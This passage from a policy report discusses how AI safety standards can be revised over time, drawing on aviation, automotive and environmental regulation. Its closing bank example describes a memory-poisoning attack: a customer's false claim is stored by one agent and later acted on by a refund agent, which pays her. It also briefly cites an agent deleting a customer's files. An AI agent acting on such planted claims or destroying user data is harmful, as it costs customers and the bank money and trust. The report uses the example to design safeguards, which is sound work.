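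Schuett and colleagues give an example of how early rules could go wrong. Developers had mostly taught models to refuse harmful requests by training them on human ratings of their answers. By 2024, research suggested that acting directly on a model's internal representations of harmful behaviour might work better. A rule requiring the older technique would have discouraged developers from switching.

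The proposal rests on seven stated assumptions, and Schuett and colleagues accept that if some are wrong, relying more on rules might be better. One is that regulators can judge a company's methods even though they know too little to prescribe them. This puts a heavy burden on a few skilled assessors, as the Overarching Properties did. Another is that frontier developers are rich enough to cope with uncertain rules, which is reasonable for OpenAI or Google but much less so for a small company building a product on one of their models.

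The most serious difficulty is that practice may never settle enough for the rules to become specific. Anthropic's policy has moved in the opposite direction. Its safety levels were modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories, which even specify where hand-washing sinks should go. Within 13 months, Anthropic had replaced some of its specific tests with a requirement for a reasoned argument. US nuclear regulation also began with detailed rules and later moved towards principles, as Schuett and colleagues acknowledge.

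Feakins and colleagues object to hardening for a different reason. They criticise a proposal to turn successful safety-case arguments into fixed standards, because a safety case is supposed to fit one system in one setting and change with it. This is a strong objection to copying whole arguments into a rulebook, but a weaker one to standardising individual points that most good arguments share, such as keeping test questions out of the training data.

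### Planned adaptation

*Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) searched for US programmes that routinely update their rules. It uses the term "planned adaptation" only for programmes in which officials commit in advance to re-examine a policy from scratch and systematically try to gather new evidence for the review.

Only five of the 32 initiatives the researchers examined qualified. Some agencies changed rules without gathering evidence, while others gathered it but left their rules as they were. Six of the initiatives were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any agency had carried out these reviews.

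The most developed programme is for air pollution, where Congress requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its health standards for six pollutants every five years. Agency scientists summarise the research, outside specialists check the summary, and other officials decide whether to change the standard. The EPA has often missed this deadline, and it began several reviews only after people sued.

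The reviews nevertheless changed what the standards measured as well as the limits they set. The standard for airborne particles originally covered all sizes. After studies linked the smaller particles most strongly to illness, the EPA narrowed it to particles under 10 micrometres and later added a limit for those under 2.5. An AI standard might need a similar change if, for example, the computing power used in training stopped being a useful sign of danger.

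Congress also funded ten years of research for the upcoming particle reviews. AI standards bodies could likewise commission slow studies well before they need the results. Anthropic's policy, for example, depended on evidence about biological weapons that laboratory trials could not produce in time.

In all five programmes, one group assesses the evidence and another changes the rule. After cargo doors on some DC-10 airliners failed in flight, critics accused the FAA and others of resisting the accident investigators' recommendations. Congress made the investigators, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), fully independent in 1975. The authorities have since adopted more than 80% of the board's recommendations. METR has a similar role when it reviews Anthropic's risk reports, but it works under voluntary agreements and Anthropic can redact its evidence.

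The idea has spread since 2010. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018), a report on a 2016 conference, applies it to subjects including self-driving cars and synthetic biology. But McCray and colleagues found that it rarely has committed supporters. Companies may prefer a poor rule to one that keeps changing, and agencies are reluctant to spend scarce money reopening old decisions. Officials also asked whether it is fair to enforce a rule that they may soon relax. In the most prominent programmes, the pressure to adapt came from outside the agency. A voluntary AI standard's promise of regular review will therefore probably lapse unless someone outside the committee can insist on it.

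### Expiry dates

Wansley (2016) explains in *Cost-Benefit Analysis as a Commitment Device* why outdated rules survive. An agency weighs costs and benefits when it issues a rule, but the assumptions behind that analysis can soon become obsolete. Officials may then leave the rule alone because they have other priorities, regulated companies press them to, or doing nothing is easier.

An expiry date discourages inaction, because the rule disappears unless someone renews it. This is also its main weakness, since anyone who wants less regulation only has to delay the renewal. The public could also lose a necessary safeguard because a standards committee was late, which happens often, as it did with the EU's AI Act.

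It would be safer for a standard's permissions to expire while its safeguards stayed in force. For example, a standard could accept a particular test as sufficient evidence for 18 months. If the committee failed to renew the test, each developer would have to justify its own evidence, as it does when no standard exists. This would protect the public, but the committee's delays could create extra work for careful companies, so the committee would need enough staff to meet its deadlines.

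### Reviewing all the documents together

Standards bodies usually review one document at a time, so they can easily miss a conflict between two. A joint review would check whether a developer could satisfy the core standard, its supplements and the related security and privacy standards all at once.

Aviation has a partial precedent. SAE International's *SAE AIR6988*, the statement of concerns that preceded ED-324, covered the software, hardware and system standards together.

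As with the automotive standards, the number of pairs to check grows faster than the number of documents, and some conflicts involve more than two documents. If different organisations own the documents, the reviewers may also have no power to correct the conflicts they find. Reviewers can save work by taking a few realistic products through the whole set, as an applicant would. This finds the conflicts that matter for those products but can miss those that affect others.

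### Incidents and capability results as triggers

An incident can also trigger a review. The NTSB investigates every civil aviation accident and studies near misses as well. This works because aviation has enough small failures to learn from. The same approach suits ordinary AI failures, such as an agent that deletes a customer's files. For a rare catastrophe, however, a review after the first incident would come too late.

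Results from capability tests can give earlier warning. A standards body could, for example, reopen its security requirements when a model first completes a realistic cyberattack without help. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) sets out the main argument against relying on agreed lists of warning signs, which is that experts understand capabilities poorly and new ones emerge quickly, so any list may be inaccurate and incomplete. In response, the paper argues that companies could agree on a list through a faster body than ISO, such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

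The tests can also become outdated. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reports that many benchmarks date from when models were much simpler, and that leading models now get high scores on widely used safety tests. A test that almost every model passes can't show when models have changed. Some evaluations also take weeks or months, and a newer model may be available before they finish.

These problems are less serious when a result only starts a review than when it forces a company to pause. A false alarm that starts a review takes up some committee time, and the company has less reason to dispute the result. Standards bodies can therefore use several review triggers and set them low. They should also set a deadline for the next review in case none of the triggers works.

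### When a supplement is enough

After a review, the committee must still decide what to change. Four tests can help, applied to each part of a standard separately. They are inferences from the aviation and automotive cases, although the first two have partial precedents.

| Test | A supplement is enough if | Rewrite that part of the core if | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed assumptions | The false assumption affects a few passages or one component | Most of the objectives depend on it | SAE International compared assumptions; the dividing line is an inference |
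| Objectives that no longer fit | Fewer than half need replacing or removing | More than half do | Salay and colleagues counted techniques; the figure of one half is an inference |
| Conflicts between supplements | A rule on which document prevails would solve the problem | Several supplements replace the same objective and their versions don't fit together | Inference from Holloway and Graydon's trial |
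| Repeated exemptions | They all concern one new technology | Unrelated products need exemptions from the same requirement | Inference from the FAA's special conditions and exemptions |

The figure is one half because, once a supplement replaces most of the objectives in one part of a standard, developers work mainly from the supplement and have to search the core for the objectives that still apply. But counting objectives gives each one equal weight, and one failed objective on independent testing may matter more than five on record-keeping.

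The share of techniques that do not apply also depends on which techniques the committee counts. About 40% of ISO 26262's techniques for individual software units did not apply to trained networks, compared with only 19% of its software techniques overall. The tests therefore apply to each part separately.

The first test should count most, because a false assumption often causes the other problems. The other three are useful when nobody has noticed that the assumption is false. For example, a series of similar exemptions may be the first sign that a requirement no longer makes sense.

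A standard can fail the tests before a committee is ready to rewrite it. If nobody knows what evidence should replace the old objectives, the committee can limit what the standard covers and leave other products to individual approval, as ED-324 does.

### From one chatbot to a team of agents

Suppose a committee wrote a standard with 20 objectives for chatbots that answer bank customers' questions. The committee assumed that one model talks to one customer, that every conversation starts fresh, and that a person reads each answer and decides what to do about it.

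A bank now wants to use the standard for a team of AI agents. One agent reads complaints, another checks accounts and a third pays refunds. They share notes that last for months.

In January, a customer falsely writes that the bank has agreed to refund all her late fees. The first agent saves this as a fact. In March, the refund agent finds the note and pays her. No single message looks alarming, so testers who examined the agents' answers one at a time would probably approve them all.

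All three of the authors' assumptions are false for this product. The committee goes through the objectives and finds the following:

| Part of the standard | Objectives | Still fit | Need replacing | No longer apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management, records and incident reports | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Testing the answers | 7 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Limits on conversations and human oversight | 5 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

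Nine of the standard's 20 objectives fail, all in the two technical parts, where they make up 75% of the objectives. The management part is as useful as before. The overall failure rate of 45% suggests a supplement, but it doesn't reflect how concentrated the failures are.

The committee had already tried two supplements, one for memory and one for teams of agents, but their rules on records conflict. The bank must delete a customer's details on request under the memory supplement, but the team supplement requires it to keep every message between agents for a year. A rule that the bank must remove personal details from the stored messages would easily fix this.

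A second, harder problem is that a bank could pass both supplements without ever testing several agents over several months, the conditions in which the false refund happened. Both supplements replace the core objective that testers start each test with a fresh conversation. The memory supplement calls for tests of one agent over many conversations, and the team supplement calls for tests of several agents on one task. A third supplement could cover the combination, but the committee would need another when the next feature arrived.

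The committee has already exempted a refund agent, an appointment agent and an agent that blocks stolen cards from the requirement that a person read every answer. These products have little in common, so the problem is probably the requirement itself.

The committee should therefore keep the management part and rewrite the two technical ones, carrying over the three testing objectives that still fit. Under the new text, the assessment would cover the whole team, including its memory and the tools it can use. Following Khlaaf's proposal, the bank would define the team's operational design domain, including which accounts it may open, how much it may refund and whether an agent may start other agents. The bank would then have to show that the team stays within those limits and that a customer's own statement can never authorise a payment.

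The new text still covers a single chatbot, which counts as a team with one member and no lasting memory. Banks that still use a single chatbot could therefore keep most of their existing evidence, which removes one of the main objections to a rewrite.

Perhaps nobody yet knows how to test such a team over a full year. Until someone does, the standard could require staff approval for refunds above a small amount and require the agents' notes to expire after 30 days. The false note from January would then be gone by March. A customer who planted a note on Monday and asked for the refund on Friday could still succeed, but she would get less money.

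If the bank later wants its agents to start other agents, a supplement will probably be enough, because the committee would still be assessing a team within set limits. If it wants them to retrain themselves on their notes, the committee will have to apply the four tests again, because customers would no longer be using the team that the bank tested.
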